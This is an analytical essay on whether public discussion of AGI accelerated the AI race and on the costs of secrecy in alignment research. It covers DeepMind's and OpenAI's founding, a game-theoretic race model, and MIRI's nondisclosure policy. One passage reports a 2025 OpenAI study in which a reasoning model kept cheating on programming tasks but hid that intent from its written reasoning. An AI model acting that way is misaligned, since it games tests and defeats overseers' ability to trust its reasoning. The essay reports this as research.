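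More people may enter the field, the people in it may spend more, or rivals may hurry. Each effect needs different evidence.

| Effect | What would show it | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| More people enter | A founder gives the talk as a reason, in something written at the time | Founders who had already decided, and later praise whoever inspired them |
| More money | A funder raises a budget after hearing the argument and before results or revenue would justify it | Budgets that follow sales or cheaper chips |
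| Rivals hurry | Dated internal messages that change a schedule, a salary or a safety test because of a competitor | Ordinary competition between products |

OpenAI's founding is unusually well documented because Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman made their early emails public. Most founding stories come from interviews given years later, when the people involved have reputations to protect.

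### DeepMind, Thiel and the Singularity Summit

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, when few investors would pay for research on AGI. Legg already had ties to the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. According to a LessWrong commenter, he had commented on the blog where Yudkowsky then wrote, won a cash prize from the institute, discussed its strategy on his own blog, and taken part in its 2010 Singularity Summit. The comment was on *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities*, a post arguing that AI doom talk and capabilities research feed each other.

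The investor Peter Thiel gave money to the institute and had helped start the summits. Hassabis has said in interviews that he and Legg went to the 2010 event hoping to meet Thiel. They did, and press accounts credit Yudkowsky with the introduction. Thiel's firm later invested about £1.4 million. Shortform (2026), summarising an interview with Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby, reports that Luke Nosek, a partner at the firm, pushed for the investment when most people considered AI a dead end.

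The meeting got DeepMind's founders money that they would have struggled to find elsewhere in 2010, but it did not create new entrants, since they had already decided what they wanted to build. Commercial interest followed only two or three years later. Google started a deep-learning team, Google Brain, in 2011, AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and by the end of 2013 both Google and Facebook were competing for the leading researchers. A group as strong as DeepMind's could probably have raised money on ordinary terms by then. The Transformer also came from researchers at Google outside DeepMind, who tested it on translation, so it is hard to argue that large language models depended on Thiel's early investment.

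DeepMind's bigger effect on the race may have been the alarm it caused. Musk had invested in the company, by his account to keep an eye on the technology. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014.

### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Bostrom published *Superintelligence* that summer. He argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might be impossible to control, and that whoever built the first one could gain a decisive lead over everyone else. Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He praised Bostrom's book and thanked Dario Amodei and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director at the time, for reading drafts.

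Three months later Altman sent Musk an email, which is included in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on LessWrong. Altman thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI and thought he could recruit many of the 50 or so best people.

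The risk argument made AI seem important, but it became a reason to compete only when combined with the belief that nobody could stop AI. Someone who accepted only the risk argument might have lobbied for regulation instead. Altman and Musk were in fact planning an open letter about regulation, but in June Altman proposed waiting to release it until the project was under way.

The same emails show the other two effects. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion, to avoid "sounding hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. The $1 billion they announced was an exaggeration. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

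On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had joined. The next day, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI needed a high sense of urgency and should achieve something significant within six to nine months. These messages, all from OpenAI's side, show that OpenAI hurried because of DeepMind. They contain only hearsay about how DeepMind reacted and no evidence about whether its research sped up.

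It is less clear how much Bostrom's book contributed. In the 2015 emails, the stated reason for the project is Google, not the book. A commenter on the compilation pointed out that both men had read the book and had met Bostrom at least once that year, so it was part of the background to the project.

Musk tells a different story about the origin. At the trial in 2026, he testified that the idea took shape after a heated argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans (Mint, *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2*). AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) quotes him as wanting a "counterpoint" to a company that had all the money, computers and talent. Accounts differ on when the quarrel happened. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates it to 2013, and the New York Times to a birthday party in July 2015, two months after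 Altman's email. If the later date is right, the quarrel may have hardened Musk's views but can't have started the project. The jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it did not have to decide which of these stories was true.

Readers of the emails also disagreed about what would have happened without the fear. One thought that Musk supported OpenAI because he was afraid of Page, that it would not have launched without Musk, and that slightly clearer conversation between the two men might have prevented the launch. Another replied that people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing there is and believe they can do it better than anyone else, so without the story about Page they would have found some other fault with whoever was ahead.

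Commercial interest would have paid for a lot of AI research anyway. In early 2016 Brockman listed what his recruits could earn elsewhere. One had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, and another was making $165,000 plus $600,000 in stock at Google. But the market was not yet paying for a new, independent laboratory whose stated aim was AGI. So OpenAI is the best case of talk about AI risk leading to a new entrant, and the researchers it gathered went on to build GPT-3. The rough estimate from OpenAI's compute trend suggests that GPT-3 brought models of its size forward by about a year. If so, that year is a better measure of the talk's effect than OpenAI's present size.

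One new laboratory can also lead to others. Amodei and others left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly over disagreements about safety, and Musk launched xAI in 2023. Each new company added to the competition the other laboratories faced. The trial judge remarked that Musk, despite the risks he described, was creating a company "in the exact same space."

### Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

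On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). His reasons were that Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

Altman knows first-hand about the OpenAI decision because he made it. However, his 2015 emails to Musk are about Google and DeepMind, and Yudkowsky's ideas could have reached him through Bostrom, who drew on them. The claim about DeepMind is consistent with the contacts at the 2010 summit, but it doesn't establish how long the founders would have needed to find another investor. The claim about interest in AGI is true of some people but hard to measure. Amodei had read Yudkowsky years earlier but didn't decide to work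 on AI until he saw results.

Altman's comparison of Yudkowsky with "anyone else" is an opinion, and a rather strange one given what the people who built AlexNet and the Transformer contributed. Yudkowsky had been publicly accusing companies like OpenAI of endangering everybody, so it suited Altman to make him partly responsible. Altman presented it as a compliment, though, and added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. Yudkowsky had blamed Musk for wrecking an early spirit of cooperation by launching OpenAI.

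On LessWrong, one reader accepted that Yudkowsky might have been important to OpenAI's founding but doubted that OpenAI was pivotal for capabilities. The reader also thought that profit, power and status would be enough to draw people in from then on. Others argued that companies will try to build AGI sooner or later if it is possible, and that without any warning the world might have reached it slightly later and completely unprepared. This is a good argument for having given the warning, but people who make it accept that the acceleration was real.

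### Why knowing about rivals can make a race more dangerous

In the autumn of 2013, before any of this had become an open race, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a mathematical model of one. There are $n$ teams. Each has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

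$$\text{score}=c-s$$

The team with the highest score builds the first AI. Its project succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, $1-e$ if a rival succeeds, and 0 after a disaster, where $e$ measures enmity. At $e=0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e=1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The result depends on what the teams know. For example, two teams with $e=1$ and $\mu=2$ might turn out to have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2.

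If neither team knows how capable it or its rival is, a team that cuts corners on safety wins the race slightly more often, but every win is more dangerous. With these numbers, the two effects exactly balance when both teams are completely safe, and the risk of disaster is zero.

If each team knows only its own capability $x$, then in equilibrium it chooses a safety level of $s=x/2$. A weak team takes more risks because it would probably lose otherwise. The stronger team wins with $s=0.75$, which leaves a 25% risk.

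If both capabilities are public, only the gap of 0.3 matters. Suppose the leader chose a safety level of 0.5. The weaker team could then overtake it with any level below 0.2, and at $e=1$ even a small chance of its own success is better than losing. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its safety level to the size of the gap:

$$s=1.5-1.2=0.3$$

The risk is now 70%, although neither team has become any more capable.

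Knowledge can also make the leader safer. With capabilities of 2 and 0.5, the leader can see that nobody is close and takes full precautions. Averaged over all possible draws, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster:

| Case | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, $e=1$, $\mu=2$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
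| 2 teams, $e=0.5$, $\mu=1$ | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, $e=1$, $\mu=2$ | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the second row, where enmity is lower and capability counts for less, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. In the third row, adding three teams raises the risk from zero to 60% even if nobody knows anything. In the model, OpenAI's founding would have raised the risk in two ways, because it added a team and because that team's backer thought it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won.

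The model also gives a reason to worry about discussing development paths. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI teams in 2013 were close to the model's no-information case, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI was or which route would lead to it. If someone argues convincingly in public for one route, every team learns roughly where it stands. In the first row, that knowledge alone raises the risk from zero to at least 33%.

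This result follows from the assumptions that one team wins everything, precautions always slow a team down, all teams are equally hostile, and nobody can regulate them or make a binding agreement. The model calculates the probability of disaster, so it shows how a race makes developers careless but not how much sooner AGI arrives. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, challenged the assumption about precautions, since an AI system may need to be safe in some respects to be useful at all. The commenter also suggested adding a regulator to the model. Companies that lose customers when their products fail have a reason to take precautions against failures customers notice, but the disasters in the model may come without any such failures as a warning.

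The first assumption matters most. If several companies can build AGI within months of each other and share the market, finishing second is not a catastrophe, and the weaker team has less reason to take risks. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who testified for Musk's side at the trial, thought the first assumption was realistic. He said the company that develops AGI first would have a very big advantage and that its lead would keep growing.

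### Forum posts and famous speakers

As a participant in the 2021 LessWrong thread pointed out, a famous person's announcement that a focused project could build AGI now is more likely to start a race than another forum post is, partly because more people would read it. People who can't judge the technical claim are also more likely to believe a famous speaker, and each rival knows that the others have heard the announcement. A government that privately doubts the claim may still act on it because it expects other governments to.

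Physicists tried something similar in 1939. Szilard was not well known enough to reach the American president, so he helped draft a letter about the possibility of an atomic bomb and had Albert Einstein sign it. Roosevelt set up a committee, which at first received $6,000 for experiments. Einstein's fame got the idea a hearing, but most of the money came only after a British study had concluded that a bomb was feasible. The large American effort began two years after the letter.

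Obscure writing also sometimes reaches powerful people. In December 2015, a week after OpenAI's launch, Scott Alexander published a blog post arguing that giving AI research away could be dangerous. On 2 January someone emailed the link to Musk, who forwarded it to his co-founders. Within an hour, Ilya Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. The post apparently encouraged caution about publishing, but an argument for racing could have reached them the same way.

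The heads of the laboratories now make the prominent claims about AGI themselves. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026) reported that Google's leaders were signalling that AGI was within reach. At Stanford in June, Hassabis described "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and worried about a race to the bottom (Stanford GSB, 2026). Investors and governments hear these claims directly, so an unknown person who repeats them adds very little.

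Companies also use publicity to discourage rivals. Willison (2026) quotes an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board in which Altman said one step would have the advantage of discouraging others from releasing similarly powerful models and making it "harder for new efforts to get funded." ChatGPT came out eight weeks later and had roughly the opposite effect. Google's managers declared a "code red," and Microsoft agreed to invest billions more in OpenAI. A working product made them hurry, and its effect is hard to compare with that of anything a writer can do.

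### "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027"

Two long publications fall between the forum post and the famous person's announcement. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed from its alignment team that spring, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays totaling about 165 pages. He extrapolated trends in computation and algorithms and called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible. He expected the US government to take over its development eventually, and argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China. He was in effect publishing the high-level idea, but he wanted laboratories to guard their algorithms much more closely.

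Critics said the essays would help cause the race they described. Gideon Futerman, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Aschenbrenner had presented AI as a matter of national survival, which makes racing look necessary and cooperation naive. Rob Bensinger of MIRI agreed that AGI might come soon but thought racing towards it would get everyone killed.

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), drawing on a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, warned that talk of a race makes precautions and cooperation less likely even if no race exists. One critique quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the US–China race largely a fiction, promoted by people who gain from it, and says that the actual race is between American companies. That may be too strong, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China isn't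 racing now, it may feel compelled to if the story becomes widely believed.

Aschenbrenner had answered part of this in advance. He expected the Chinese government to recognise the importance of AGI whatever he wrote, and he argued that a comfortable American lead would leave time to work on safety. In the race model, a large lead does make the leading team careful, but only while the lead stays large, and public urgency encourages the team behind to catch up. His argument also assumes that AGI gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that losing the race is much less frightening without that advantage, because other countries could catch up.

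The clearest financial effect of the essays is on Aschenbrenner's own business. He started an investment fund at about the same time, with backers including the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that it managed more than $1.5 billion. Its investors were willing to bet on his forecast. Buying shares from other investors doesn't directly fund data centres, although higher share prices make it easier for companies to raise money. The companies' largest plans were also older than the essays. In March 2024, The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing a supercomputer that might cost $100 billion.

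The evidence that discussion influenced policy is weaker. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Aschenbrenner had predicted something similar five months earlier, and some of the commission's staff may well have read him, but that doesn't prove he influenced the recommendation. Washington had also been competing with China for years, and had restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes journalists who wrote that Biden's senior officials had privately told them that every move on AI aimed to stop China from getting there first. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) says arms-race language has been dominant since 2022, and describes how officials and companies use it to resist regulation.

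*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which an American company automates its own research, China steals its model, and the two countries race. In one ending the AI kills everyone, and in the other the leading company slows down in time to regain control.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI companies, wrote that stories like the scenario AI 2027 were practically marketing material for OpenAI and Anthropic, which want people to believe that AGI is imminent. The researcher Saffron Huang thought the scenario made a frightening outcome more likely by presenting it as hard to avoid and giving little attention to the opportunities to prevent it. AI 2027 says that it is a prediction and not a recommendation, and it invites people to argue against it. It also says that its authors do not endorse many of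 the choices in the happier ending. Despite these clear statements of intent, readers can believe the prediction and ignore the advice.

In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the United States might have to pause AI development, Vance responded by asking what would happen if America paused and China did not. He had taken much the same position in Paris in February, two months before *AI 2027* appeared, when he said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The scenario gave him more to worry about, but there is no sign that it made him want AI development to go faster than he already did.

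## How open discussion helps alignment research, and what secrecy costs it

Kokotajlo and his co-authors asked readers to argue with *AI 2027*. Alignment researchers need the same kind of criticism. They are trying to make a system safe before anyone has built it, and the problems they choose depend on what they expect it to be like:

- With a large neural network, researchers need ways to find out which goals it has picked up in training.
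- With a Bayesian network, they have to state a goal in terms of its variables and make sure that the goal means what they intend.
- With an emulated person, they have to ask whose brain to copy, and whether editing the copy or running it very fast would change its human motives.

Someone who spends five years on one of these problems may have little to offer if developers build a different kind of system. The argument for openness starts from there:

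1. Alignment researchers choose their problems by guessing which path will lead to AGI.
2. Most of these guesses are wrong, as people on both sides of the 2019 exchange more or less agreed.
3. Researchers are bad at finding the mistakes in their own guesses, but other people can find them if they hear the guess and the reasons for it.
4. Many of the people best placed to do so are machine-learning researchers who don't work on alignment and belong to no private circle.
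5. A researcher who hides a guess from capabilities researchers therefore also hides it from many of the people who could correct it.

The fourth step is the easiest to dispute, because private conversation would be enough if a dozen trusted colleagues could catch nearly all the mistakes. But one LessWrong commenter thought it extremely valuable for alignment researchers to understand why the best capabilities researchers expect their approach to work, even if the alignment researchers disagree. Few capabilities researchers would explain this to someone who refused to say anything in return.

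### Four costs of silence

The 2019 commenter who suggested publishing only part of the reasoning behind a forecast also listed four drawbacks of having no good public discussion of timelines.

Secrecy makes alignment researchers more likely to be wrong, and so to do less relevant work. One commenter was sceptical of any reasoning that nobody had written down and exposed to public criticism. But public criticism doesn't always help. The people around MIRI had argued for their views openly for years before the success of deep learning surprised them. A commenter on MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy* complained that Yudkowsky had mocked neural networks, played down the importance of computing power and misrepresented Moravec, whose forecasts turned out better. If that is fair, the relevant objections were already public and he did not accept them.

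Silence also wastes time, because everyone has to work out the same arguments alone and guess why others hold their views. Suppose 30 researchers each need two months to decide whether scaled-up deep learning could lead to AGI. Together they spend five years of work. If one of them publishes the reasoning and the other 29 each take a week to check it, the total is about nine months. The saving is smaller in practice, since people who work something out independently sometimes find errors that readers of a finished argument miss.

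The third problem with secrecy is that it hinders common knowledge, which a group has when everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. Researchers at three companies might each be willing to support stricter safety tests if they knew that researchers at the other two shared their worries. If they all keep quiet, none of them can count on the others.

Finally, secrecy makes the field less credible to outsiders, including other AI researchers. In a discussion of MIRI's secrecy, a commenter suggested that an organisation might also publish nothing because it has failed to produce anything publishable, or because its staff enjoy believing they have exciting secrets. Outsiders can't tell these cases from real caution, so they have little reason to defer to people who may have nothing to show.

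Commenters on a 2024 post added that people who are afraid to say things may also become afraid to think about them. Someone outside the leading laboratories can't easily see how far research has got, and so tends to overestimate how new an idea is. A researcher who is then too frightened to test the idea never learns that it fails, and can go on believing for years that it is dangerous.

### Millidge's argument about the smaller field

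Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher who has also worked on alignment, argued that norms of secrecy hurt alignment more than capabilities. There are far more capabilities researchers, and they could easily share and build on one another's results because universities and, until recently, most industrial laboratories rewarded publication. They also tend to get clearer feedback from experiments and better mentoring. If alignment, the smaller field, restricts its own communication, it falls further behind.

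Millidge didn't think that a circle of trusted insiders could solve the problem. Requests to judge whether ideas were dangerous would overload such a group, and most of the insights a young field needs come from people who are not yet in it. Einstein was a patent clerk when he did his early work, and could hardly have done it if a few elite universities had kept theoretical physics to themselves. Millidge also considered what would have happened if only the machine-learning experts of 2012 had learned about later advances. Almost everyone who has contributed since would have been shut out, and progress would have been far slower.

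Some invented numbers show why size matters. Among 50 alignment researchers there are 1,225 pairs who could exchange ideas:

$$\frac{50\times 49}{2}=1225$$

If the fifty alignment researchers split into five closed groups of ten, only 225 pairs of them can still talk to each other. A thousand capabilities researchers who split into five closed companies lose about the same share of their pairs, but each company still has 200 people who can talk to one another, four times as many as in the whole alignment field. The laboratories have recently been publishing less, which therefore weakens Millidge's comparison but doesn't reverse it.

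But his premises also suggest that publication may help capabilities research more than alignment research, even though secrecy handicaps alignment research. Capabilities research has more people, better feedback and more computing power, so it can use a public idea faster. Which field gains more probably depends on the idea. An argument that some approach will scale is more useful to capabilities researchers, while a method for detecting when a model is lying is more useful to alignment researchers.

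A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed a compromise in which several safety organisations would share a private research space. Outsiders could join by signing a non-disclosure agreement, without becoming employees. The writer worried that few good people might join, because academics want to publish, and that every new member would make a leak more likely. The person who proposed an earlier version had found that it did not solve a problem that any of the researchers contacted had.

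### Two research programmes that had to name a path

Alignment researcher Steven Byrnes published a public series in 2022 on what he calls brain-like AGI, in which he divided the brain into two parts. One part, which includes the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge and learns about the world during life. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn drives and sends signals that reward or discourage what the first part does. A developer who copied the learning part would still have to choose the drives.

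The alignment question is which drives would make such a system care about people. A simple inborn circuit can respond to sugar because the tongue has sensors for it, but the body has no sensor for a friend's disappointment. The learning part of the brain forms that concept only later, and differently in each person, so it is unclear how a fixed circuit could respond to it. Humans somehow manage this, and Byrnes wants to find out how. To pose this question, he had to say that AGI might have separate learning and reward systems like the brain's, because a model trained only to predict text doesn't have inborn drives of this kind.

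Byrnes has argued that understanding the brain's learning algorithm would mostly help capabilities, while understanding its social drives would mostly help alignment. If he is right, public discussion of brain-like AGI can also help alignment by encouraging neuroscientists to study the social drives.

The other example is Paul Christiano, who has said that his early proposals for language-model agents anticipated later systems. In his approach, known as amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving these to copies of an AI model. Developers then train the model to give the answer the person and the copies reached together, and repeat the process with the improved model. Many of today's agents also break a task into steps and write out their plans in words.

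These proposals raise the question of whether a system is safe if people approve of every step it writes down. The question makes sense only for a system that works through readable steps, so nobody could have asked it without mentioning that design. It later became a practical question. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that when they penalised a reasoning model for writing that it intended to cheat on programming tasks, it kept cheating but often stopped mentioning it.

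Christiano's proposals don't seem to have sped up capabilities research much, if he is right that several people developed such agents independently. It is harder to say how much they helped alignment research. The claim that he anticipated later systems is his own assessment, and developers adopted readable reasoning mostly because it improved performance. Still, people who had spent years thinking about how to oversee written reasoning steps were better prepared for models that produced them. Byrnes's work hasn't been tested in a comparable way, because nobody has built the kind of system he describes.

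### Byrnes's case for waiting

Byrnes is also one of the clearest defenders of withholding ideas. In *“Endgame Safety” for AGI* (2023), he described a conversation he sometimes has with other alignment researchers. They ask how he thinks developers will build some part of AGI, and he declines to answer because his opinions are either wrong or dangerous. They object that they need the answer for their alignment work. He replies that for now they should work on the many open problems that don't depend on it, or plan for each possible answer. If his idea is right, he argues, some AI researcher will publish it sooner or later, and the alignment work that needs it can begin then.

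A commenter objected that engineers can't solve a problem they aren't allowed to discuss freely. On this view, researchers might make more progress by acting as if all the dangerous secrets were already out. Byrnes replied that sharing such a secret would let someone start on an alignment idea now, but it would also supply a key ingredient of AGI, and the alignment idea can wait.

Whether waiting costs anything depends on what is holding AGI back. Suppose that publishing X now, instead of waiting for someone else to do so, makes it public $h$ years earlier, and that this brings AGI forward by $s$ years. Then

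$$\text{extra time for work that needs X}=h-s$$

and all other alignment work loses $s$ years. With $h=3$:

| What holds AGI back | AGI comes earlier by | Work that needs X gains | Other alignment work loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the missing idea X | 3 years | nothing | 3 years |
| X and other things | 1 year | 2 years | 1 year |
| Only chips or money | nothing | 3 years | nothing |

Byrnes is right if X is the only missing piece, because AGI then arrives a fixed time after X becomes public. Publishing three years early gives nobody more time to work with X and leaves three fewer years for all other work. He is wrong in the last row, where publishing early doesn't bring AGI any sooner and waiting loses three years of useful work with X.

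Byrnes places himself near the top of the table. He thinks AGI needs important new insights, and that the world already has far more computing power than AGI would need once someone has them. People who expect AGI to come from ever larger versions of today's models would put most ideas near the bottom. The evidence on implementation and independent discovery also suggests that a broad idea is rarely the only thing missing. But someone with good reason to think their own idea is an exception should not rely on that general pattern.

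Another objection is that waiting leaves alignment researchers very little time between the publication of X and its use. Byrnes supplies much of the evidence for this himself, in a passage meant to show why people should not leave all safety work until the end:

- Researchers in that late period will have to hurry, because somebody less careful may deploy AGI first.
- Conceptual work can take years, and hiring ten times as many people doesn't make it ten times faster.
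- Researchers may see a failure in front of them and not know how to fix it, or may hide it with a superficial repair.
- If the right solution is to start again with another approach, there won't be time.

These are good reasons to do as much as possible early. They support publishing X when something else will delay AGI for years, because researchers could use that delay to study X, but not when X alone holds AGI back, because the late period is then equally short whether or not X is published. They also make it more wasteful to plan for every possible answer, since someone who divides their time equally among five candidate designs spends only a fifth of it on the correct one.

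Byrnes's prediction that somebody will publish X looks less reliable than it did in 2023. Outsiders got a working recipe for models like o1 only from DeepSeek's paper, so an alignment researcher who had waited for publication would have started after the method was in use. Byrnes had considered that a company might keep X secret. If DeepMind did so, for example, its own safety team could do the work, and the company could go more slowly because its rivals lacked the idea. That is a reasonable hope only if the company has a capable safety team, lets it delay a product, and knows that no rival is close. Secrecy would also exclude everyone outside the company from the work, including Byrnes's questioners.

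One supporter of his post admitted that alignment researchers need some progress in capabilities to test their methods and to see what AGI might look like. The supporter thought alignment research would eventually have got stuck if machine learning had stayed at its 2007 level for 50 years, but believed that the field was still very far from that limit and should not hurry towards it.

### Leake's case for publishing almost nothing

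Leake (2024) took a stricter position in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*. She described nearly all ideas about AI as potential "exfohazards", information that does harm if it spreads beyond a trusted group. She argued that alignment researchers should share such ideas only in private with people they trust, or not at all, but admitted that no infrastructure for private sharing existed.

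Leake argued that alignment has to succeed before capabilities research produces a superintelligence, so she judged a publication by whether it helps alignment more than capabilities. She thought it almost never does. More people work on capabilities, and they have more resources. A small mistake in carrying out an alignment method can also produce a system that is capable but not aligned. Most importantly, alignment is harder and requires more work in which each step has to wait for the one before, so a slight acceleration of AGI takes away time that additional researchers can't replace. She accepted that alignment research would be harder without public communication, but preferred this to the present situation.

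In terms of the formula for the expected speed-up, her test is to publish only if

$$\text{expected time saved in alignment}>\text{expected speed-up of AGI}$$

This is a sensible test, but it should count the sequential time that publishing can save as well as the time it uses up. If each step of alignment research has to wait for the last, a mistaken assumption early on delays everything after it. Suppose a post would bring AGI forward by one week, and has a one in twenty chance of exposing a mistake that would have delayed a critical line of research by a year. The expected saving is 52/20, or about 2.6 weeks, which is more than the week lost. If the chance were one in a hundred, the expected saving would be about half a week, and it would be better not to publish. Nobody has measured these chances, and without an estimate of how often public criticism catches important mistakes, the difficulty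 of alignment doesn't settle whether to publish.

Leake also argued that the size of a harmful effect hardly matters, because many small harms add up. But small benefits also add up, and it is hard to know whether a typical post does harm or good.

One of Leake's critics wrote that nobody can think about aligning AI without thinking about AI, and that a civilisation's best people can't do their best thinking in "paranoid secrecy." The critic also asked where the rule would stop, since research on generating music brings money into AI, and scientists who model vision in primates may help somebody build a better network. Should Pearl, Turing and Babbage, the critic wondered, have kept quiet as well? Leake's defenders could answer that a rule with unclear borders can still be right about central cases. One of them added that work that makes AI more useful without making it safer in the long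 run is also dangerous, because profitable products attract more investment in capabilities.

### MIRI's policy of not publishing by default

MIRI tried a version of this secrecy for several years. In November 2018, it announced that it would keep its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety.

Fear of helping capabilities research was only one of MIRI's reasons for secrecy. MIRI also thought that its half-finished ideas would help few outsiders, and that writing them up would take time away from research. The post, published under Nate Soares's name, described MIRI's aim as "deconfusion", or learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. Soares compared the early stages of this to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who discovered many facts about electromagnetism but could pass them on only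 through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed them into a few equations.

MIRI considered two ways its research, if successful, might affect capabilities. It might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates an upper and a lower limit for each result. This makes errors visible but doesn't make computers faster, so everyone should publish work like it. Or the research might resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a cat by itself but helped researchers develop the machine learning that can. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind of insight it would find, and concluded that it should wait before releasing anything.

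It had also noticed that this worry made its researchers shy away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet examined. They reported thinking more freely in closed sessions where they promised not to share what they said. The new policy let them discuss an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to publish. This is the opposite of the critics' claim that secrecy discourages thinking, but both effects could be real. Researchers who believe their ideas may be dangerous think more freely behind closed doors, while people who work alone and have no closed sessions to join may stop thinking about theirs.

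MIRI expected the policy to have major drawbacks. Recruiting and judging new researchers would be harder, and MIRI would get less outside criticism, help other groups less and have less to show donors. It also expected social and practical problems. Even so, it predicted a significant net gain in speed.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on the directions it had begun in 2017. Soares wrote that the secret project he had been most excited about had "largely failed." Its aim was to find a practical foundation for alignable AI that did not rely on gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a neural network's weights. He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue the work. MIRI published other research that year, including Cartesian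 frames, a new way of describing an agent and its environment, but warned that its public work did not represent all of its research.

MIRI then moved towards public argument. Its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024) put policy and communications ahead of research, and its *April 2024 Newsletter* (MIRI, 2024) called broad public communication and policy change the new top priority. MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and more hopeful about governments after the public's reaction to ChatGPT. In a footnote to the strategy update, one staff member dissented, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term.

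This is a striking change from the time of Taylor's complaint about her unwritten post on timelines. MIRI reported that in an autumn 2023 poll, most of its researchers gave a median of nine years until AGI. A few months later, it asked people who had kept quiet about the risk of extinction to start discussing it with friends and family. It also said it wanted to keep talking to highly technical audiences, because only they could test its views. MIRI was not admitting that secrecy had failed, since it could publicise the danger and its timelines while still withholding technical ideas about how to build AGI.

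### What MIRI's record can't show

We can't tell from the evidence whether secrecy made the project fail. MIRI began its secret research directions and its secrecy at about the same time, so we can't separate their effects. Its earlier, open research hadn't solved alignment either, and neither has anyone else's. The project was also unusually ambitious, since it aimed to replace the method behind nearly all modern AI. And if secrecy did keep a dangerous insight from the laboratories, outsiders wouldn't know.

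MIRI also said publicly in 2018 that it was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, so anyone could object that developers would reach AGI before the alternative was ready. It withheld the details. Its record is therefore better evidence about hiding technical work than about refusing to name a development path.

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), an account of a later project at MIRI, gives other explanations for weak results. The team had too little research experience and lacked concrete problems, and Soares considered even a short weekly meeting too great a burden. One participant in such a private project worried that an inexperienced team had a small chance of success but, if it shared its ideas, perhaps a 15% chance of substantially helping capabilities. The participant also found it hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance, and came to want less privacy once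 the team had research directions that needed outside comments.

Taylor wrote that MIRI told her and other researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

One reader thought this made no sense. Secrecy towards the public could be wise, but people who understood the alignment problem needed to talk freely with each other to have any advantage over the rest of the world. Others replied that armies and intelligence services routinely share secrets only with those who need them. Such rules limit the damage when a trustworthy person makes a mistake, and an organisation may have to adopt them before it has anything dangerous to protect.

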